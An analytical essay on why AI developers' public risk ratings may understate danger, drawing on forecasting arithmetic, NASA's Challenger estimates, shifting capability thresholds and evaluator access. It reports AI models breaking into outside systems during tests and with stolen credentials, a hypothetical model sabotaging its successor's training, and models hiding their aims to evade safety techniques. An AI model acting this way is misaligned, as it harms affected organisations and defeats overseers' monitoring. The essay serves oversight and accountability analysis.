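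Even a clear finding that someone is sincere applies only to that person. The brokerage houses that Hong and Kubik studied promoted optimistic analysts whether or not those analysts believed their own forecasts. Over time, such a house could fill its senior posts with sincere optimists who would give the same high forecasts in private as in public, even though they held those posts because the house rewarded optimism.

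## Claims that outcomes cannot score

The students in Buehler's studies found out within weeks or months whether they had finished on time. Many claims about risk are never tested so clearly. The event may be so rare that its absence proves little, the result may come long after people have acted on the claim, or the wording may be loose enough to fit any outcome. Optimists can therefore keep making such claims, sincerely or not, and nothing forces them to correct themselves.

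### How little a quiet decade proves

Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance each year, another gives it 5 percent, and ten years pass without one. The chance of that was 99 percent (0.999^10) under the first forecast and 60 percent (0.95^10) under the second. The decade therefore favours the first forecaster by about 1.65 to 1 (0.99/0.60). Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should now be about 62 percent confident in the first. Each further year without a catastrophe multiplies the odds by only about 1.05, so reaching 20 to 1 would take about sixty years in total.

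A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, because it is 50 times as likely under the second forecast. But even if 5 percent is exactly right, there is a 60 percent chance that a decade will pass without one, which would make the second forecaster look like an alarmist. If 0.1 percent is right, that forecaster can go on warning people for a whole career without being clearly refuted. The rarity of catastrophes therefore makes it hard to identify people who overstate the danger as well as people who understate it.

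The wait becomes impractically long for smaller probabilities. Telling a yearly risk of 0.01 percent from one of 0.1 percent at odds of 20 to 1 would take about 3,300 years without the event. These figures also assume that the risk stays the same, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and a safe year with one model is weak evidence about the next.

### Pooling evidence from several companies

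If ten companies each ran the same risk independently, six calendar years would supply as much evidence as sixty years at one company.

The nuclear industry has pooled evidence in this way. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count three accidents that melted a commercial reactor's core, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis published before all three accidents, had predicted one per 20,000 for reactors in the United States. At that rate, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be only about 4 percent, so the prediction was probably too low, at least for the world's reactors as a whole.

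The study's estimate was too low because it left out some causes of accidents. Benjamin and colleagues point out that only Fukushima came from a kind of risk the study had analysed, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to what it predicted. The study had not allowed for the poor control-room instruments at Three Mile Island or the operators' errors at Chernobyl. Any safety estimate that adds up the known ways a system can fail leaves out the unknown ones, and each omission lowers the total. Honest analysts can therefore underestimate risk even when nothing rewards them for optimism.

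Even so, the study came within a factor of four to ten of the accident rate before any of these accidents had happened. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), call it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from AI as capable as humans, because "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." Their objection is right about calibration, and it applies to alarming estimates as much as to reassuring ones. But the reactor analysts' estimate was informative even though they had no past meltdowns of this kind to calibrate against. They did have failure records for pumps, valves and other parts, and AI developers have much less evidence of that kind.

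Pooling works only if the risks are independent. One tsunami caused all three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima, so counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence. The same problem applies to quiet years. Suppose the ten AI companies train and test similar models in similar ways, so that a shared flaw would make them all fail together. If the chance of that is 5 percent a year, the chance of a quiet year is 95 percent whether there are ten companies or one, and it again takes sixty years to reach 20 to 1. If half of each company's risk is shared and half is its own, it takes about eleven years. Outsiders don't know how much of the risk is shared and can't learn this from quiet years.

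### Precursors

Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they can provide evidence sooner. Suppose two forecasters agree that one serious near miss in ten turns into a catastrophe. If one puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent a year, that forecaster should expect a near miss in 1 percent of years. If the other puts it at 5 percent, that forecaster should expect one in half of years. A year without a near miss favours the lower forecast by almost 2 to 1, and five such years favour it by more than 20 to 1.

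The weak point is the assumption that both forecasters agree that one near miss in ten turns into a catastrophe. A forecaster who thinks only one in 500 does can put the yearly risk at 0.1 percent and still expect a near miss every other year. Counting near misses would then not separate the two forecasts, and the forecasters would argue instead about how close each one came to disaster.

People also have to count near misses properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. One outside partner had built all four tests, so the incidents are closer to one precursor than to four independent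 ones. The count also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set that this search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA lost the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986, on the Shuttle's 25th flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers at NASA put the odds of such a loss at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put them at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implies that NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

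The engineers disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100.

The 24 safe flights before the accident only slightly favoured the managers' figure over the engineers'. The chance of that record was almost 100 percent on the managers' figure and 79 percent on the engineers', a ratio of about 1.27 to 1. The accident was 1,000 times as likely on the engineers' figure, so all 25 flights together favoured the engineers' figure by nearly 800 to 1.

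The engineers had probably been too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model and thirty years of flight experience to estimate the risk at different stages. It put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12, a figure Benjamin and colleagues reproduce. A newspaper report quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) gives slightly different figures of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen.

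The flight record up to and including Challenger was enough to discredit the managers' figure, but not to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10. The chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss would be 0.79 percent at the lower risk and 0.80 percent at the higher. The 1 in 10 estimate comes from a model and may be somewhat too high, because it implies that NASA had only about an 8 percent chance of completing 24 flights safely.

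Precursors to the Challenger accident could have helped sooner. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The failure of one of these seals later destroyed Challenger. NASA officials knew about the erosion and were reassured by it. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut three times as deep as the worst erosion, so they said the seal had "a safety factor of three." Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

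Each safe flight also strengthened the officials' confidence without reducing the danger. Hamlin found that the risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after the accidents revealed those causes. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed analysis just before the Challenger flight would have put the risk at about a fifth of its actual level.

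Feynman concluded that management exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", but left open whether it did so for its own benefit or for the public's. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* says that managers believed the reliability figure and gave it in testimony. It also traces the problem to the earlier Moon programme, when NASA stopped making formal risk estimates because they were disturbingly high and might worry the public. This is evidence of a motive for not calculating the risk rather than for reporting a false number, but not calculating the risk can leave managers with the same mistaken belief.

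### Results that come too late

Some claims concern events whose effects might not appear for years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists the danger that a model will carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. It adds that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage nobody noticed.

Suppose a model tampers with its successor's training, raising the chance of a catastrophe in the following decade from 1 percent to 3 percent. The decade would still have a 97 percent chance of passing without a catastrophe, and the claim that the model was safe would then appear to have been right. If a catastrophe did happen, investigators would have to trace it back through several generations of models. At its usual pace, Anthropic would issue 20 to 40 risk reports during that decade, and each would support decisions about what to build and release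 before anyone knew whether the first report had been right.

Claims about what a model can do today are easier to check, since another test can contradict them within weeks. But they are only part of the argument for safety, which usually depends on what the model would do in situations that have not yet occurred.

### What "very low" commits its author to

Loose wording can make a claim impossible to score even when the event is neither rare nor distant. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. No company's public claims cover all the important questions either. Cotra therefore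 thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" such claims. The essay calls for companies and outside investigators to produce and publish far more concrete evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Cotra works at METR, which carries out such investigations, but the essay gives only personal views.

In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues rated the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), this meant that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. This explanation replaces one vague term with another. The rating fits whether or not a catastrophe follows, because a risk that is very low but not negligible allows for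 both outcomes.

People can check the calibration of many numerical forecasts, but they can't score a set of "very low" ratings until somebody decides what the words mean. A number would not make a single forecast much easier to refute, as the arithmetic of quiet years shows, but numbers would still show how large a disagreement is. Two people who both call a risk "very low" may mean 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, the two ends of the range that Feynman found at NASA.

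Vague terms become harder to interpret when an argument combines several of them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic called it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had found, and "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment existed. Reading these terms as 1 percent and 60 percent gives a 0.4 percent chance of uncontained misalignment, while reading them as 5 percent and 50 percent gives 2.5 percent, about six times as much.

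The company still commits itself to something when it publishes a rating. "Low" is worse than "very low", so readers can tell from a change of rating which way the company thinks the risk has moved. But each label covers a wide range. In a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the risk had risen while the label stayed the same. The company later moved the rating to "low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), reads the company's detailed arguments as pointing to "very low", with the higher rating added because of greater uncertainty. Mowshowitz agrees with that choice, but readers who see only the label can't tell whether the company's best guess went up or its confidence went down.

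The rating also depends on narrower claims, some of which people can check without waiting for a catastrophe. Anthropic argues, for example, that its monitoring would probably catch a model that misbehaved often. Mowshowitz objects that the company noticed its models' accidental internet access only when it went back through old transcripts. An objection like this can weaken the case for a rating but can't show that the rating was wrong. Cotra is therefore right about the headline claims but less so about the supporting arguments, which are specific enough to challenge.

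Publishing more evidence would help with those arguments, but companies have reasons to hold it back. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR also found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled everything.

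### Thresholds that move

A company can make a vague claim precise by naming a threshold in advance, but it can also change the threshold later. Feynman found that NASA had changed its definition of failure for the Shuttle's engines. The American aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared in many of the Shuttle's blades, NASA counted only a complete fracture, and on that definition no engine had failed. Feynman allowed that the cracks might be only a maintenance problem, because inspectors might catch them in time, but nobody knew that the cracks would always grow slowly enough for that.

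Anthropic redefined two of its capability thresholds in the months before its August 2026 risk report. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its policy's change log. A model now reaches this threshold if it can replace the scarce experts whose knowledge is the main obstacle to making such a weapon. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes must be able to use the model for the whole job, from design to release, in place of a recruit it would otherwise need from perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

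Mowshowitz accepts that this is a reasonable main scenario but worries that the company will now look only at that one. A model that opened an easier route to such a weapon without the need for a leading specialist might not count. But the narrower wording gives outsiders a more definite claim to examine. For example, MCNAIR has reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace this kind of expertise.

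The other change concerned the doubled pace of AI progress that is one way of reaching the threshold for automated research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's improvements multiplied a model's effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. The company must also think that progress is likely to accelerate further.

On 8 July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI only offset a slowdown in progress, a case the earlier wording had left open. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its normal pace without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal, AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but nobody sees any acceleration. Anthropic excluded this case because the forces slowing progress might go on cancelling out AI's contribution. It said that it wanted the threshold to mark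 the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize."

The reasoning is sensible, and the new rule is in one way easier to check, since people can observe the actual pace of progress better than they can estimate the pace in a world without AI. But the timing looks suspicious, because the change took effect a week before 15 July, the date on which the August report assessed the company's models. Mowshowitz finds the new wording acceptable, though harder to parse, and objects in general to developers changing their rules. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects the developer to change the threshold or find another way round it. The purpose of setting thresholds in advance was to bind companies when they would be most tempted to make excuses, so companies should sometimes follow a rule to their own disadvantage,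 even when it looks wrong. Mowshowitz also concedes that companies must be able to relax rules on good evidence, or they will never write strict ones, and expects developers to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it falls short of a threshold.

Later events do not suggest that Anthropic had put the research threshold out of reach. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a share-sale filing that it had met its threshold for a doubled pace of progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress,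 not on what it had observed in current models. In its document on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. The policy allows this by counting a doubling that the company either observes or expects. That makes the threshold more useful as a warning, since the company can act before the acceleration happens. But whether the company has crossed the threshold can now depend on a forecast, and two people with the same evidence may disagree about that forecast.

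Anthropic keeps past versions of its policy online with the changes marked, so anyone can apply an earlier threshold to a later model. A developer that changes a threshold could do this itself and give its verdict under both wordings in the next risk report. Readers could then see whether the change affected the decision and, if it did, judge whether the company's reasons justified the change.

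## Whether AI safety claims are made under the same conditions

Readers who suspect a company of moving a threshold for its own convenience are treating it like a stockbroker or a railway planner. We can set out that comparison as an argument with four premises:

1. The claimant gains from error in one direction.
2. People act on the claim before anyone knows the outcome.
3. Understating the risk costs the claimant little afterwards.
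4. Readers cannot check the claim.

Therefore, we should expect such claims to understate risk on average, even before we have any evidence of bad faith.

The first premise explains the direction of the bias, and the third explains how it can grow. The second and fourth explain why nobody corrects it in time. None of these premises requires anyone to lie, since a company can promote sincere optimists or release models that tested well by chance.

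The conclusion is an expectation and could be wrong in a particular case. Road promoters, like railway promoters, wanted approval, yet traffic on the roads in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' sample was higher than forecast on average. Each premise can also be partly true, so how much bias to expect depends on how well each premise fits AI companies.

### What a developer gains

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a "structural conflict of interest" at AI companies. A developer competes on capability, speed and market position, and it also decides when its own systems are too risky to release. According to the paper, this puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or approve a model too early to meet a launch date. The paper cites only one source for this pressure, and several of its authors work for organisations that test or audit AI and would benefit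 from more auditing. But the conflict itself can be established without a survey, because it follows from developers making the release decision.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document Anthropic filed to sell shares, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Those commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic has to keep growing quickly. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, each month's delay in releasing it would cost about $560 million in revenue.

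Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI can increasingly improve itself. A similar ability is a threshold for stronger protections under the company's safety policy. The company therefore has a commercial reason to want a model to reach that threshold, but also a reason to want it to fall short, since reaching it would require those protections.

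These figures describe what developers gain from releasing models, not from shading a claim. A stock analyst could benefit a little from each extra cent added to a forecast, but a developer benefits mainly when the shading changes what it is allowed to do. Suppose a policy requires expensive safeguards for any model that scores 60 or more on a test of dangerous abilities. Lowering a score from 62 to 59 would save the whole cost of the safeguards, while taking 3 points off a score of 40 would save nothing. The temptation to shade is therefore greatest near a threshold, and if developers gave in to it, a suspicious number of models would score just below 60. No one can look for that pattern yet, because developers release too few models and rely too much on judgement in rating them.

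Customers provide a weaker but more constant reward. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic courts businesses by emphasising its concern for safety. This gives the company a reason both to make its models safer and to make them look safer, and customers can't easily tell which it has done.

### Decisions that come first

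The second premise holds for almost every safety claim, because a risk rating is meant to inform a decision about a model whose effects nobody has seen. But that decision commits AI developers less than including a railway in its plan committed the Swedish government. Developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release or withdraw the model.

Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, lose that option. Anyone can then copy and alter the model, and Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the original developer often has no practical way to detect or repair what others do with it. Finances can also limit the choices of companies that keep their weights private. An $800 billion bill for computing power makes a long pause difficult, whatever risks the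 company finds next.

### What understating the risk costs

In the model of a claimant with two rewards, the penalty depended on the gap between the report and the truth. But most of what an AI company loses after an accident depends on the accident itself, not on what the company had said about the risk. If its AI system breaks into a hospital's records, the company faces the same repairs and angry customers whether it had rated the risk low or high. These losses give it a reason to prevent accidents, but only an indirect reason to describe the risk accurately.

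The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against AI safety claims that are deceptive. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), it reportedly wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also sought testimony from Anthropic executives. Even before any penalty, a company that expects investigators to read its internal estimates has more reason to keep its published estimates close to them.

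Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November added another possible penalty. Investors who lose money can sue a listed company over a misleading statement that affected the price they paid. According to The State of AI, a small news site, Anthropic would give hostile lawyers and politicians a written admission if it described the danger in the terms its staff use, but if it played the danger down, one of its senior researchers would be on record contradicting it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, had publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, while judging current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026).

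Securities law protects people against losing money on shares, but most of those whom a catastrophe would harm own none. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic said little in the filing about the risks to everyone else. The financial penalty is also limited, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of their first day of trading. If an accident caused $10 trillion of damage, the owners would bear less than a fifth of the cost even if a court took everything. Financial penalties therefore become weaker relative to the harm as the harm grows, and there would be none for human extinction.

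Shareholders might also punish caution. According to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, analysts could decide that Anthropic was slow and too safe if a competitor released a more powerful model first, even if Anthropic had made the right choice.

Lawsuits can also penalise candour. In November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from breaking the state's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, about which the plaintiffs write that "Defendants are not wrong." The plaintiffs quote the 25 percent chance that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave of AI's future going "really, really badly", and a passage from the share filing, then only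 days old, about harm too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

A company that had said less would have given the plaintiffs less to quote, but it might still have been sued. Meta was sued even though Mark Zuckerberg's remark that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns" was much milder. The complaint also rests on incidents, such as one in July when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Candour may therefore add only modestly to any one company's legal risk.

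Damage to their reputation is the penalty companies have faced most often so far. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outside systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later retreated from this claim. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of the safety movement, included the letter in a list of the company's failings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Amodei replied that it could have been handled better. The episode led to an embarrassing correction and an argument on social media. The company's share sale a few weeks later was still very successful, although we can't know what the shares would have fetched otherwise.

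Even a large penalty does little to deter misleading claims if it is unlikely to be imposed. Suppose a company can call a risk "low" or "moderate", and that by saying "moderate" it would certainly lose 10 units through delays and bad publicity. If it says "low", it loses nothing unless someone later proves the rating misleading, in which case it loses 100. On average, the company does better by saying "low" if the chance of such proof is under 10 percent. Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about how likely a rare one is, so that chance may well be under 10 percent even when the rating is wrong.

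### Who can check

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside testing of advanced AI as it stood in December 2025. Most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. The few with more access worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence when they tested, what they examined and what they published. Readers of a company's public documents usually could not tell whether the company had softened or left out bad results. Even so, outside testers at government institutes in Britain and the United States found problems that developers fixed before release.

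Access has improved since then. METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 used evidence the company had not published, so at least one outsider could check some of the claims. The public still has to trust METR's summary, and evaluators often depend on a developer's goodwill for access.

Readers can download an open-weight model and test it themselves, but the documents that come with it contain few claims to test. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. All but two had a model card, a page describing the model, and about three-quarters had fields about safety. But the safety sections often contained only general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, without explaining how anyone had tested the model or when its safeguards failed.

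The number of safety-related terms in a model's documentation was almost unrelated to how often people downloaded the model. Counting words is a crude measure of the quality of a safety claim, but we would expect some relationship if users rewarded developers for careful documentation.

When readers can't judge safety claims, the market can also favour less careful developers. Suppose two developers both say their safeguards work, but one spent $50 million on testing and the other spent $5 million. Customers who can't tell the difference won't pay more for the first developer's model, so that developer makes less profit and has a reason to cut its testing. Brundage and colleagues call this adverse selection. It makes the average claim less reliable even if neither developer lies, and it would put pressure even on a company whose staff all wanted to be accurate.

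### Who stays and who leaves

Employees can check claims that outsiders can't, so it matters who they are and what happens when they object. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough, and most of their early recruits came from the AI safety community. The company now has more than 5,000 employees. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) interviewed three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, and reports that it has at times struggled to preserve its original culture. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

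Several people left the leading AI companies over safety in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

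Departures like these can lower a company's average internal risk estimate without anyone changing their mind. Suppose employees' estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true risk, and the most alarmed 16 percent resign. The average estimate of those who remain will be about 0.29 standard deviations too low, even though every estimate is honest. This is the same selection effect as the winner's curse, applied to people instead of projects. If everyone was already too alarmed, the same resignations would make the average more accurate.

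Recruitment could change a company's average estimate of risk more than resignations do. Suppose 100 early employees put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent on average, and 900 later recruits put it at 2 percent. The recruits lower the company's average from 10 percent to 2.8. If ten of the early employees then resign, it falls only to about 2.7. Resignations matter more in a small team that writes risk assessments. In a team of ten with five people from each group, the average is 6 percent, and it falls to 5 if two of the early employees leave. If safety-minded staff followed Bengio's advice, such teams would lose the members most likely to object to a low risk rating, though the public might learn more from them after they left.

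Some alarmed people do stay and speak openly, as Hubinger and Amodei have. But both men's figures are about the future of AI, and neither shows whether the people who rate current models have become more optimistic as colleagues joined and left.

Better records could show how departures, hiring and time at a company affect its staff's risk estimates. A company could ask staff the same precise questions every few months and have an outside body collect the answers anonymously and mark which respondents later left. If leavers had given higher estimates than colleagues with similar jobs and experience, departures were removing pessimists. The data would also show whether new recruits arrived with lower estimates and whether the estimates of those who stayed fell over time. The survey would need some questions that can be settled early, such as whether a particular safeguard will fail a test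 within six months, to find out who was right.

Exit interviews would help too, provided people can speak freely. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the effective altruism movement's online forum, alleges that Anthropic put concealed clauses in severance agreements to stop former staff from criticising it, and dropped them only after OpenAI drew criticism for a similar practice.

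### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Companies can also dismiss safety researchers. OpenAI dismissed three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a case that became public on 1 October 2026. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), they had worked on the investigation into the July break-in, in which the company's agents entered Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials.

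Chan (2026) reports both accounts of the dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain exactly what the researchers had done. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a public letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

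The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to protect confidential information, especially about its security weaknesses, and working on safety does not excuse a genuine breach. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the three as writing that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". If staff think that speaking frankly with an evaluator could get them fired, they will share less, and outside reviewers will see a more reassuring selection of the evidence.

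Three dismissals are also too few to reveal a pattern. Kisgen and colleagues had the careers of 177 people to compare, which allowed them to show that Moody's held back its pessimistic analysts. A similar study of an AI company would compare the promotions and dismissals of staff who objected to a release in writing with those of similar colleagues who did not. It would also need to include objectors who turned out to be wrong.

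### Reasons to overstate danger

AI companies can gain by making risks look large, not only by making them look small, as assumed so far. A warning that a model could help attack a power grid implies that the model is very capable, and it may convince buyers of this more readily than an advertisement would. Ortutay writes that the combination of AI's enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

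Warnings can also support a company's position on regulation, since persuading legislators that AI is dangerous may let it help write the rules. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress, and Calvin criticised it because it would have overridden parts of state law while making it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others.

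But speaking about danger has also had downsides for Anthropic. The company warned investors in its IPO filing that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Amodei points out that Anthropic supported California's AI safety law when regulation was very unpopular.

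These pressures affect different claims, and a company can respond to both. "AI could be catastrophic" and "our model is safe enough to release" are compatible, and a developer that wants to appear both powerful and responsible has reason to exaggerate the first and understate the risk in the second. Amodei's figure of 25 percent is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's ratings of its own models are pessimistic. An exaggerated warning about the distant future also would not make up for a risk rating that is too low today, because people use the two for different decisions.

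Critics and evaluators have their own reasons to sound alarmed. Charities that warn about AI need donors, and evaluators need governments and the public to believe there are risks to evaluate. Their warnings also meet most of the conditions in the argument, though any bias would be toward overstating risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Nobody can score that claim, readers can't check how many researchers hold it, and Adler would probably face few consequences if it were wrong. He may be sincere, and so may a company that rates its own risk as low.

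Alarming forecasts can also become more extreme when people repeat them. The plaintiffs in California describe Amodei's 25 percent as the chance that things go really, really badly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent as the probability that AI destroys humanity. This is a much stronger claim, since things could go very badly without killing everyone. Amodei may have made both claims at different times, but a reader who sees only the second could easily think he is more pessimistic than he is.

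The evidence on stock analysts' incentives came from thousands of job changes, whereas the evidence on AI critics' incentives is mostly a plausible motive. The direction of evaluators' incentives is even less clear, because a frightening report may attract attention and money, while a mild one may keep a developer willing to grant access.

### Admissions against interest

People usually believe a claim more readily when it hurts the person making it. Anthropic's share filing seems to be full of such claims. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the filing's section on risk runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. The company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside it share the concern.

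The length is weaker evidence of candour than it appears. The law requires companies to disclose such risks. A company that omits one may be sued if it comes about, while one that lists too many loses very little. A list of things that could happen also contains no probabilities, so it can be alarming without contradicting a rating of "low". Mowshowitz thinks the filing considerably understates the danger, because it mentions extinction only briefly and treats misaligned AI as an ordinary business matter. Mills considered its risk warnings some of the most extreme ever given to investors. Both descriptions can be accurate, since Mills was comparing the filing with those of other companies, and Mowshowitz was comparing it with how serious the danger is.

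In a more damaging admission, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." If so, a future rating of "low" will be less reliable than the same rating is now. A company interested only in appearing safe might have written something vaguer, although the filing's lawyers may have wanted the sentence for legal protection.

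Actions that lose a company money or political support are harder to explain as legal caution. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed several such steps by Anthropic, including a delay to its Mythos model, strict filters on biological questions, a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies and a dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees about the losses but suspects that other considerations forced several of the steps. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence that its ratings are accurate, because people can make sacrifices to reduce a risk and still underestimate what remains.

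### Where the argument applies

Decisions come before outcomes for nearly all of these claims. The other three premises depend on who is speaking and about what.

| Claim | Error that pays | Likely cost of that error | Can readers check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer says its own model is safe enough | Understating risk, especially near a threshold | Growing, but uncertain and capped for catastrophes | A few outsiders can, in part |
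| A developer says its model has a dangerous ability | Either direction | Small unless tests contradict it | Often, once others can use the model |
| A developer says AI in general is dangerous | Either direction | Lawsuits and political backlash for alarm, little for reassurance | Hardly at all |
| An open-weight developer describes its safeguards | Understating risk, or saying little | Little from users | Yes, with enough skill and money |
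| An evaluator gives a verdict on a developer | Either direction | Loss of reputation or access | Rarely |
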